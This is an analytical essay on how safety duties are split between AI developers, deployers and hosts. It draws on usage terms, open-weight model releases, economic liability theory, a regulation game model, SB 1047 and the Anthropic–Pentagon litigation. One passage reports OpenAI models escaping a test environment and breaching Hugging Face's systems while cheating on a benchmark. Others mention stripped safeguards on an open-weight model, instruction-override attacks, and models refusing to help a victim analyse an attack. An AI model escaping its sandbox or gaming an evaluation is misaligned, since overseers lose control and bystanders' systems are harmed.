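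The more general duties do worse on the delegation test. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to evaluate whether outputs are appropriate for their use, "including where human review is appropriate". An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* made customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Customers know their own purposes better than the developer, but these clauses do not define what customers should look for or provide for anyone to check that they have done so, so as safety measures the clauses are deflection.

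Anthropic's customers must also tell their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Intercom, whose products can use Anthropic's models, puts a similar duty on its retailers. The shopper is the last to receive the warning and cannot pass it on. A shopper who asked a retailer how long a kettle's guarantee lasts could check the answer by asking the retailer again.

In 2022, OpenAI still had a process for reviewing customers' applications in advance. That October it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It said it would monitor for violations instead. Reviewing every application would be a great deal of work for a company with so many customers, but a review can catch a badly designed product before anyone uses it, while monitoring starts only after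 people are exposed. OpenAI now requires advance approval for national-security, intelligence and law-enforcement uses, and for services that give third parties direct access to its models. Building a model into an app does not by itself require approval.

OpenAI gives API customers who worry about being sued a financial reason to keep safety features on, and this incentive does not depend on routine inspection. The company promises to defend customers against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, but they lose this protection if they disabled, ignored or did not use the relevant filters and safety features. The protection does not cover injury claims. Anthropic's terms generally require a customer to defend the company if someone sues it over a use that broke its Usage Policy.

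OpenAI's terms for agents, which can take actions such as buying things for a user, make the user responsible for what the agents do and for overseeing them. Users can reasonably decide which accounts an agent may open. They are also supposed to review its actions and communications, as appropriate to the task and its possible consequences, but the agent saves them less time the more they review.

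An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, but points out that carmakers have to plan for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, whether or not a contract forbids it. On this view, a developer that can foresee a common misuse has to design for it even after banning it in a usage policy. The essay recommends that deployers assess the risks of particular uses but not systemic risks, which arise from the interaction of many products and companies.

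### When the output is dangerous whoever asks

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for "a few exceptions" to their rule. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful regardless of what anyone does with it, so they think it is important to train models to refuse requests for it. They put the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text in the same category.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person depicted has consented. A model can therefore refuse these images reliably only by refusing all intimate images. They consider that trade-off worthwhile and say many developers make it, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

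This seems a bigger concession than the exceptions. If it can be right to refuse all nudes, then a model's lack of context is not enough to decide where the safeguard should go. The developer also has to compare the harm a blanket refusal would prevent with the legitimate uses it would block. That comparison clearly favours defences elsewhere for phishing, but it may not for other dangers.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had not entirely excluded work on the model, since they said that aligning and red teaming models were not useless. The disagreement is narrower than the two papers' titles suggest, and is largely about how many exceptions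 there are.

Biological weapons are the most important disputed case. Detailed help with making a pathogen more transmissible would be dangerous in almost any setting, and no deployer could undo a pandemic afterwards. That is a strong reason to build a refusal into the model, even if it frustrates some honest biologists. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this argument. Judging the models of early 2024, they replied that the information was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing the cells and spreading the result. Their reply is weaker now that models are much more capable, but it is still a good argument for additional defences outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also distinguishes safeguards that developers and downstream developers can build from "societal" ones, such as physical controls and supply-chain security.

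For some of the riskiest work, Anthropic collects the missing context itself. Its real-time safeguards may block requests in certain fields, but customers can apply to its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program to have the safeguards adjusted. Claude may be unable to tell a vaccine researcher from a terrorist in a single conversation, but Anthropic can ask customers for evidence of who they are.

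A developer that sells API access can see context that its model lacks. Anthropic forbids phishing, but a single phishing email may look innocent to Claude. An account that requests hundreds of urgent messages in the names of different banks looks much more suspicious. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that detecting misuse afterwards is far easier than preventing it within the model, because investigators can examine an account's whole history and sometimes the attack that followed. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That would include OpenAI and Anthropic, but not a developer that only releases weights. The model's lack of context is a good reason not to rely on the model alone, but it does not excuse a developer that can watch how customers use the model.

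The argument also gives developers little reason to hand over fact-checking, which is much of what their terms ask of customers. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice from their argument, and say that studying models makes sense there. They cite an investigation by the AI Democracy Projects, which found that most models often answered questions about the election incorrectly. If a model gets an election date wrong, it misinforms everyone who asks. A deployer may be able to catch such an error, but the developer could reduce these errors for all deployers at once.

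The two sides have not settled how much a capable model adds to what an attacker could already do, which determines when a blanket refusal is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor think each kind of misuse needs its own assessment. In 2024, they reported that open models add little risk when used to find software vulnerabilities automatically, but substantial risk when used to generate intimate images without consent. The sides also have not settled who should pay for defences such as better email scanners, which may belong to neither the developer nor the deployer. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers should help pay for them, but knew of no legal tool that would require it.

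## The case for handing responsibility over with open weights

A developer that publishes its weights has a better excuse for leaving others to deal with misuse than one that sells API access, because it can no longer monitor or correct the copies. Supporters of open weights conclude that whoever controls a copy should be responsible for what it does. Many of them also think openness makes AI safer overall, because outsiders can look for flaws and defenders get models about as capable as the ones attackers use.

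### What the July 2026 letter asks, and of whom

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes much of this case. It is dated 24 July and at first had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. According to Microsoft, more than 270 companies and organisations signed it. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Nvidia put the letter together when the Trump administration was considering banning or limiting open-weight models.

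Most of the letter is about economics. With open weights, a hospital or a start-up can adapt a model without training one from scratch, keep its data on its own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. The letter's shorter safety argument is that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of them creates "single points of failure". Open models let many teams look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, as programmers have long done with open-source software. If attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate the attacks.

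The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They expect "a broad community of researchers and developers" to deal with the problem, and they ask policymakers to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods and to avoid "premature restrictions". They ask nothing specific of the company that releases a model. They also do not say that an organisation takes on any duty when it gains control of a copy, although that is the most natural reading of their argument.

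Under the delegation test this is deflection, because nobody in a broad community can know that a particular task is theirs. Nvidia came slightly closer to naming someone three days later, when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* quotes its announcement that the risks of misuse "must be managed wherever advanced AI is deployed". This places the work near the deployer but doesn't specify who does it. But the letter is a short plea against a ban, and some signatories do far more before releasing a model than it calls for.

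### Finding a flaw and fixing it

The best recent evidence that open models help defenders comes from an accident at OpenAI, a mostly closed developer. Axios reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help because of security concerns, so it used open models that it could run itself. The closed models presumably could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one, which is the problem of missing context that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

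The accident supports the signatories' claim that closed models are not inherently safe, but it is less clear that defenders need open weights. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would help at short notice, and a closed developer could provide one by vetting security teams in advance, as Anthropic does through its Cyber Verification Program. Nvidia argues that defenders who cannot run advanced AI on their own infrastructure lose time when speed matters most. Vetting also lets the closed developer decide who counts as a defender.

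The comparison with open-source software is weaker. A programmer who finds a bug in open-source code can often point to the faulty lines and suggest a fix. A model's weights are billions of numbers, so outsiders mostly find flaws by testing how the model behaves. Finding a flaw also doesn't fix the copies already in use.

Outsiders also use their access to remove safeguards. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and office tasks, on 1 December 2026. A day later, KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the model's licence, reported that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face, although using them breaches the licence.

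### Why Anthropic stayed out

Google and OpenAI signed the letter a few days late, although both sell mostly closed models. In *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Constantin (2026) identified Anthropic on 27 July as the only major AI lab that had not signed.

In a statement Anthropic published at about the same time, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

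His main example was biology. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending a population takes years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. We therefore can't infer much about pathogens from the Hugging Face story. A security team with a good model can close a hole in its servers soon after finding it, but a vaccine team with the same model still has to run trials and manufacture doses.

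Amodei wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. He thinks tests, rather than either side's assumptions, should determine whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

Critics suspect Anthropic of a commercial motive. Masnick notes that Anthropic has so far refused to release any open-weight model, and accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Anthropic earns its money from models that only it holds, but as Axios points out, Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Both sides stand to gain from their positions, so their motives do not help much in deciding who is right.

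### What developers do before they let go

Release documents are better evidence of what developers think they owe to others than open letters are. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is a detailed example. Before the release, OpenAI trained deliberately harmful versions itself to test whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model until it became highly capable in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It answered no to both questions. Outside experts made 22 recommendations about this testing, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the experts had marked as highly urgent.

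The card also covers more ordinary problems, and here OpenAI hands over a good deal of work.

| Issue | What OpenAI did or found | What it leaves to those who use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Users overriding an app's instructions | The larger model passed one test of resistance 78% of the time, against 92% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model | Fine-tuning it against the attacks they encounter |
| The model's written reasoning | OpenAI left this unrestricted, so that others could monitor it for misbehaviour | Filtering, moderating or summarising it before users see it |
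| Health questions | The larger model nearly matched o3, a stronger closed model, in a test of health conversations | Keeping it out of diagnosis and treatment |
| Protections around the model | OpenAI trained the model to refuse, but cannot add mitigations later | Adding "extra safeguards" in some contexts |

OpenAI gives those who deploy its open-weight models some of the means to take on this responsibility. It trained the models to rank instructions by their source, so a hosting company can set rules that an app's builder cannot override, and the builder can set rules for users. It also published the message format this ranking relies on, along with open-source code and basic versions of tools such as web browsing.

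The instruction about written reasoning is nearly delegation, lacking only a check that the work gets done. It is specific, OpenAI explains the reason for it, and any company that puts gpt-oss behind a chat window can tell that the job is its own. The passage about "extra safeguards" is much vaguer, and a small company could reasonably conclude that its own product was not one of the contexts OpenAI meant.

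Amazon hands over more responsibility with Ergo. Amazon's announcement (2026) cites customers who said open weights "put them in control of their AI". According to KIberblick's account of the licence, Amazon did not intend, design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, and anyone who builds such a product bears the risk alone. Where Ergo contributes to important decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law, Amazon requires users to provide human oversight and testing, and to notify the people who use the product.

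A company that makes recruitment software is well placed to test how Ergo treats applicants, for the reasons that favour deployers generally. But it would have to develop those tests from scratch. Amazon's safety framework requires Amazon to assess every release for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and none of those assessments would show whether a model rejects older applicants unfairly.

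Amazon does keep one useful connection to downstream companies. A business that wants to offer Ergo through an API needs a separate contract with Amazon once its total revenue, including affiliates' revenue, reaches $20 million in twelve months. This condition, which looks commercial, also lets Amazon find out who the large hosts are. Amazon could use those contracts to require monitoring for misuse, which Narayanan and Kapoor proposed as a standard for anyone who hosts a model.

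Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) justifies releasing a model within Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, partly by the model's strong record of refusing dangerous requests in chemistry and biology. That is a sensible reason while Meta runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model also has to ask what the model could do without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

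### Duties that follow knowledge and control

*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) makes a more careful argument about control than the July letter does. Lawmakers often assume that one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards, which is often untrue of open-source projects. Slater wants legal duties to reflect each party's "actual knowledge and control" and explicitly rejects the idea that openness should exempt anyone from regulation.

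California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 is Slater's main example. It requires the provider of an operating system to ask for a user's age or birth date during account set-up, and to make an age range available to apps. This requirement suits Windows or Apple's iOS, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux, the open-source operating system, may not have central user accounts. The law also appeared to cover people who had only contributed some code.

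Open-source groups objected, and legislators revised the text. The revision makes clear that the duties apply to complete operating systems and consumer applications, not to their components. It also excludes anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Companies with the accounts and the infrastructure must still provide the age signal.

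The volunteers had a strong case, since the law required them to provide information they had never collected. An AI developer, by contrast, chose the training data and ran the tests, and on the day of release it probably knows more about the model than anyone who will download it. But it doesn't know each user and can't control copies once they are released. If duties at each stage go to whoever has the relevant knowledge and control, the developer is responsible for testing and documenting the model, and whoever hosts it is responsible for monitoring. Slater appears to allow for this division, noting that open systems can incorporate safety testing, documentation and other precautions.

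The California revision also shows how hard it is to turn the principle into law. The exclusion depends on the licence, which is only a rough guide to control. A large company could publish an operating system under an open licence and still run accounts for millions of users. It would have the knowledge and control that the volunteers lacked, but might escape the duty.

### Giving up control on purpose

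A developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights, but it could have kept them, and it knew before the release that it would lose control. That loss of control is therefore a weak defense, as it would be for a manufacturer that left the off switch out of a machine.

This objection has limits, because being responsible for releasing a model is different from being responsible for everything people do with it. If a fraudster removes a model's refusals and uses it to write scam emails, most of the blame belongs to the fraudster, who could probably have got similar emails from a closed model by not saying what they were for. The developer bears more of the blame if the harm is severe and its own tests could have revealed the danger. Withholding a model also has drawbacks. OpenAI hopes gpt-oss will be useful in global health, where concerns about privacy and cost can make a hosted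 model impractical.

In its model card, OpenAI accepts part of the objection. It argues that because malicious people can modify open weights, a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of the changes they could feasibly make. On this view, the developer has more to do before release because it loses control afterward.

It is also a problem for the signatories of the July letter, who favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". A company that hosts a model can still act once such harms appear. If the weights are public, it may be too late to withdraw them by the time harm is demonstrated. For the worst harms, testing before release has to replace evidence from use.

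### Would restriction only move the risk?

Supporters of open weights reply that if careful developers hold back, people will use models from less careful ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and warns that an American withdrawal would leave the rest of the world relying on them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) predicts that people who lost access would turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, where there is less oversight. A company that replaced gpt-oss with a poorly documented model would also lose OpenAI's warning about unfiltered reasoning.

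Gomes's evidence for this shift is indirect. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These findings show that people get around restrictions, but they don't measure what happens when a developer withholds weights. The employees may well have been using ordinary hosted chatbots.

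Even if the prediction is right, it is mainly an argument against bans, and does not show that developers should be free to release models without testing or documenting them. Gomes wants verifiable safeguards on open models, including controls built into the chips that run them. Hedlin wants American developers to find ways to remove dangerous capabilities and build guardrails that users cannot easily strip out. Under Hedlin's plan, the federal government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models met set criteria for performance and safety. Strict duties could still drive smaller developers away, which is a good reason for the exemptions Amodei welcomed.

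The value of holding back also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The scores that Amazon published with Ergo in December include Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and suggest that the gap varies a great deal with the task.

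| Test (score out of 100) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Best closed model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Amazon's own software engineering tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 70.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Amazon's own very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 72.6 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

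Amazon ran most of these tests itself and, as KIberblick notes, left DeepSeek's models out of the comparison. Still, open models have caught up on one well-known coding test but remain far behind on science and on very long tasks. A developer that withholds weights today might therefore usefully delay wide access to some dangerous skills but barely delay access to others.

Developers may also be tempted to use a small gap as an excuse. To assess whether gpt-oss would advance the biological capabilities of open models, OpenAI first compared it mainly with a DeepSeek model, then added the Chinese models Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 after they came out. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so OpenAI judged that releasing gpt-oss was unlikely to make a significant difference.

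A developer can reasonably consider how little its model adds to what is already available, but each release raises the baseline for the next developer's comparison. A series of developers could each truthfully say that they had added very little, while together making a dangerous capability available to everyone. The clustering researchers who expected no harm "beyond what is already known" had the same defence. A developer that used only this comparison would never reach a point where it had to stop. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss but also judged the model against a fixed threshold for dangerous capability.

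## The case for keeping the main duty with the model's developer

Only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it. Some critics of the AI industry think the developer should also keep the main duty to prevent harm after release, whoever builds the product. The developer knows more about the model than any customer does, and when it finds a flaw, it can often fix the model once for everyone. It also tends to earn money from every use, and usually has far more staff and money than the companies that rent its model.

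### The argument against disclaimers

Researchers pressed this view in 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The European Commission's first draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, which did not suit models without a particular one. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the draft effectively exempted the developers of such models from several requirements. The AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, responded with *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), a policy brief written with researchers from other organisations and signed by more than 50 supporters.

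AI Now argued that general-purpose models carry risks into many different products, and that the companies building those products cannot effectively mitigate those risks. If the law covered only the finished products, the model's developer could "profit from a distant downstream application while evading any corresponding responsibility".

In the brief, AI Now objected particularly to the standard legal disclaimer. A developer could declare that it never intended its model for hiring or medicine, sell it to companies that use it for those purposes, and leave them solely responsible. AI Now argued that these companies lack the resources, access and ability to deal with all the risks. Amazon's licence for Ergo includes a disclaimer of this kind for high-risk products.

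The point about disclaimers is hard to rebut, because a disclaimer takes almost no effort to write and does not help a recruitment company find out what a model learned from its training data. But AI Now's broader claim about mitigation is too strong. A deployer may be unable to remove a bias that the model learned in training, but only a deployer could set the right force limit for a robot in a care home.

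The points about profit and resources have exceptions too. OpenAI earns more when customers use its API more, but a developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from a particular use. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) observes that AI Now's brief does not consider open-source AI separately. Some deployers, such as large banks and governments, are also much richer than some developers.

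### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Economists have a more exact way to decide who should have a duty. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and efforts to avoid them. The loss should therefore generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm for the least money, regardless of who is morally to blame. That party has a reason to pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the harm.

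Suppose a developer has 1,000 deployers, and its model sometimes reveals one user's personal details to another. The expected harm is $15,000 per deployer. The developer can retrain the model for $2 million, or each deployer can build its own filter for $10,000.

One of the deployers, a children's hospital, has a problem that the others don't have. The model gives adult doses unless someone says the patient is a child, so it sometimes suggests a dangerous dose. The hospital can fix this for $20,000 by adding each child's weight from its records. The developer cannot see those records. It could make the model require a weight before answering any question about medicines, but this would cost $500,000 and make the product worse for the other 999 deployers, who would each lose $1,000.

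| Invented example | Expected harm if nobody acts | Cost if the developer acts | Cost if deployers act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked details at all 1,000 deployers | $15 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Wrong doses at one children's hospital | $300,000 | About $1.5 million | $20,000 |

The developer should fix the leak by retraining the model, which costs $8 million less than having 1,000 deployers each build a filter. If 200 of them never build one, the saving rises to $9 million, because the other 800 still spend $8 million and $3 million of harm remains. A developer with fewer than 200 customers would spend more on retraining than its customers would spend on filters, so the argument is strongest for popular models.

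The answer is the opposite for the hospital. For a developer liable for the wrong doses, paying for $300,000 of harm would be cheaper than spending $1.5 million to prevent it. Children would still receive dangerous doses, even though a $20,000 solution existed. The developer could avoid this by requiring the hospital to add the children's weights, much as Anthropic's usage policy requires customers to put limits on dangerous equipment, but it would first have to learn about the problem.

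In practice, regulators don't have a table of costs like this one. Calabresi recognised this problem, and in a 1972 article he and Jon Hirschoff proposed putting liability on whoever is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. This favours making developers responsible for flaws that their own tests can reveal, because a deployer may know what its filter would cost but not what retraining the model would cost.

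### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

The example assumes that one party can solve each problem alone. Often both can contribute, and each would prefer the other to pay. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse this situation as a game. One player is the developer of a general-purpose model. The other is a specialist that adapts the model for a particular field, so it may be a fine-tuner, a deployer or both. They play in this order:

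1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to a safety level of its choice, or pulls out.
4. The specialist can raise the safety level further, or pull out.
5. The companies share what the product earns. If either pulled out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is the product's only attribute. The developer brings it to a level β₀, and the specialist then brings it to a final level β₁. Each unit of final safety earns revenue r, of which the developer gets a share δ. The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for the developer and the specialist, respectively.

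Developer's payoff = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's payoff = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last. A rule can backfire, for example, when r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the revenue is split equally.

With no rule, each company receives 0.5 for every unit of safety that either of them adds. The specialist adds 0.25, the point at which a little more safety would cost it as much as it earns, and the developer adds 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.50, and each company's payoff is 0.1875.

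Now the regulator requires a final safety level of 0.49 from the specialist and nothing from the developer. This rule makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeded 0.49. The developer moves first and can now count on the specialist to reach 0.49 even from zero. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist's payoff from complying is 0.245 − 0.2401, or 0.0049, which is still better than pulling out. The developer then gets 0.245, more than the 0.1875 it got before, so it stops contributing. The specialist does no more than the rule requires, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

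The drop can be larger. Under the formulas, with an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.40 would make the product a fifth less safe. Below 0.375, the developer does better by carrying on as before. A minimum of 0.50 or more cannot reduce safety below the unregulated level, which is why Laufer and colleagues describe the problem as weak regulation.

In the analysis, the companies can also renegotiate the revenue split after hearing the rule. In the worked case with a minimum of 0.49, the split that maximises the companies' combined payoff gives the developer about 88% of the revenue and leaves the specialist with a payoff of zero. Final safety is again 0.49.

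The table applies their formulas to several possible rules, with an equal split throughout.

| Minimum safety level | Developer builds to | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
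| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A duty on the developer alone raises safety here, but the specialist gets the benefit. A strict duty on the specialist alone raises safety even more but leaves the specialist with no profit, and a real start-up in that position would probably close or never open. Only a duty on both companies makes the product safer and leaves both better off than with no rule.

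The companies could not get the same result with a promise, because the specialist moves last. Once the developer had built to 0.50, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75, leaving the developer worse off than with no agreement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation, since a rule would require the other company to do what it agreed to.

The model therefore supports a limited point, that a rule which spares the developer can be worse than no rule. It does not show that developers should have the whole duty. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue and costs follow the squared form. They expect the proof to work for steeper cost curves too. The range of rules that backfire widens as the developer's share of the revenue grows.

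The result depends on several other assumptions:

- **Buyers pay for safety.** If they did not, neither company in the simple game would do any safety work without a rule, and a weak rule would have nothing to reduce.
- **The specialist obeys the rule.** If it ignored the rule and added its usual 0.25, a developer that had done nothing would get 0.125, less than it got by contributing. Lax enforcement would remove the temptation.
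- **The specialist can replace what the developer leaves out.** The model treats safety as one quantity that either company can add to. If a flaw is one that only the developer can fix, as AI Now believes many are, the developer cannot rely on the specialist to make up the difference.

Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. Rules again backfired when the required minimum was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist. In a separate example with three specialists, a rule that applied only to them reduced safety in two of the three fields. These results are calculations, not observations of real companies, so they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

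### California's bill on altered copies

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers responsible for altered copies of their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill mainly covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm.

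The bill extended this duty to "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software and copies fine-tuned by someone else. A fine-tuner who spent more than $10 million and used enough computing power would have become the developer of a new model and taken on a developer's duties. Below that level, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that the altered copy would not cause a critical harm. The original developer would also have had to be able to shut its models down, although the final text limited this to copies under its control.

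The spending threshold makes some economic sense, since someone who spends $10 million on fine-tuning can probably afford to test the result, while a hobbyist cannot. Opponents were more concerned about developers of open-weight models, whose duty would have covered copies they could neither see nor change. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that no developer could predict every use of its model, and that the bill would hold back open-source development.

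That objection is only partly convincing. The bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and a developer can exercise some care before giving up control. OpenAI did so a year later when it tested deliberately harmful versions of gpt-oss. But developers had reason to worry about how a court would define reasonable care when a stranger might cheaply undo their work, and they would have found out only after a disaster.

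In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context. It is a good objection to a general safety law, but a weaker one to SB 1047, which covers harms such as biological weapons, where context matters much less.

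### If the developer answers for every use

The main objection to putting the duty on developers is that a company held responsible for every use of its model will want to control every use. It would have to watch its customers closely and forbid anything it thought too risky, even if it was legal. Some customers will not accept this. The US military, for example, refused even two such limits from Anthropic.

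According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under looser rules than those for ordinary customers. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack targets itself.

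The main argument for developer responsibility is that the developer knows the model best, and Amodei used it to defend these limits. He told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the military conducted operations. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said other suppliers would never have a "veto power" over the department. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from defence work.

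Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply-chain risk in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the narrower of the two laws' definitions of a supply-chain risk. It also found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see what the military did with Claude. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

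On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result under a broader law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it held by two votes to one that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a national-security risk. One reason was that restrictions Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The court also cited a disagreement over whether Anthropic's contractual bans applied to an overseas military operation.

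Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the court's answer that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version and the military cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same pressure to agree.

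This reasoning is awkward for anyone who wants developers to have the main duty. Training is the developer's best way to prevent harm across all its customers, and the court accepted the developer's influence over the model as evidence of a security risk. The case concerned a military buyer and a statute about government purchasing, so it does not give other customers a right to a model without safeguards. It could still discourage suppliers from building in restrictions that a government might dislike.

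On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take it.

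The dispute is imperfect evidence for the objection, because Anthropic wanted the limits for its own reasons and its liability for what the military did with Claude was not at issue. The case shows how strongly a powerful customer may resist a developer's control, but not how much control developers would demand if they were liable for every use.

A narrower duty avoids much of the problem. In the invented example, the developer could fix the leak of personal details without knowing or controlling what any of its 1,000 deployers did. It would need that knowledge only to prevent the wrong doses at the hospital, and Calabresi's rule leaves that task to the hospital anyway. SB 1047 also imposed a narrower duty, covering only extreme harms and requiring only reasonable care.

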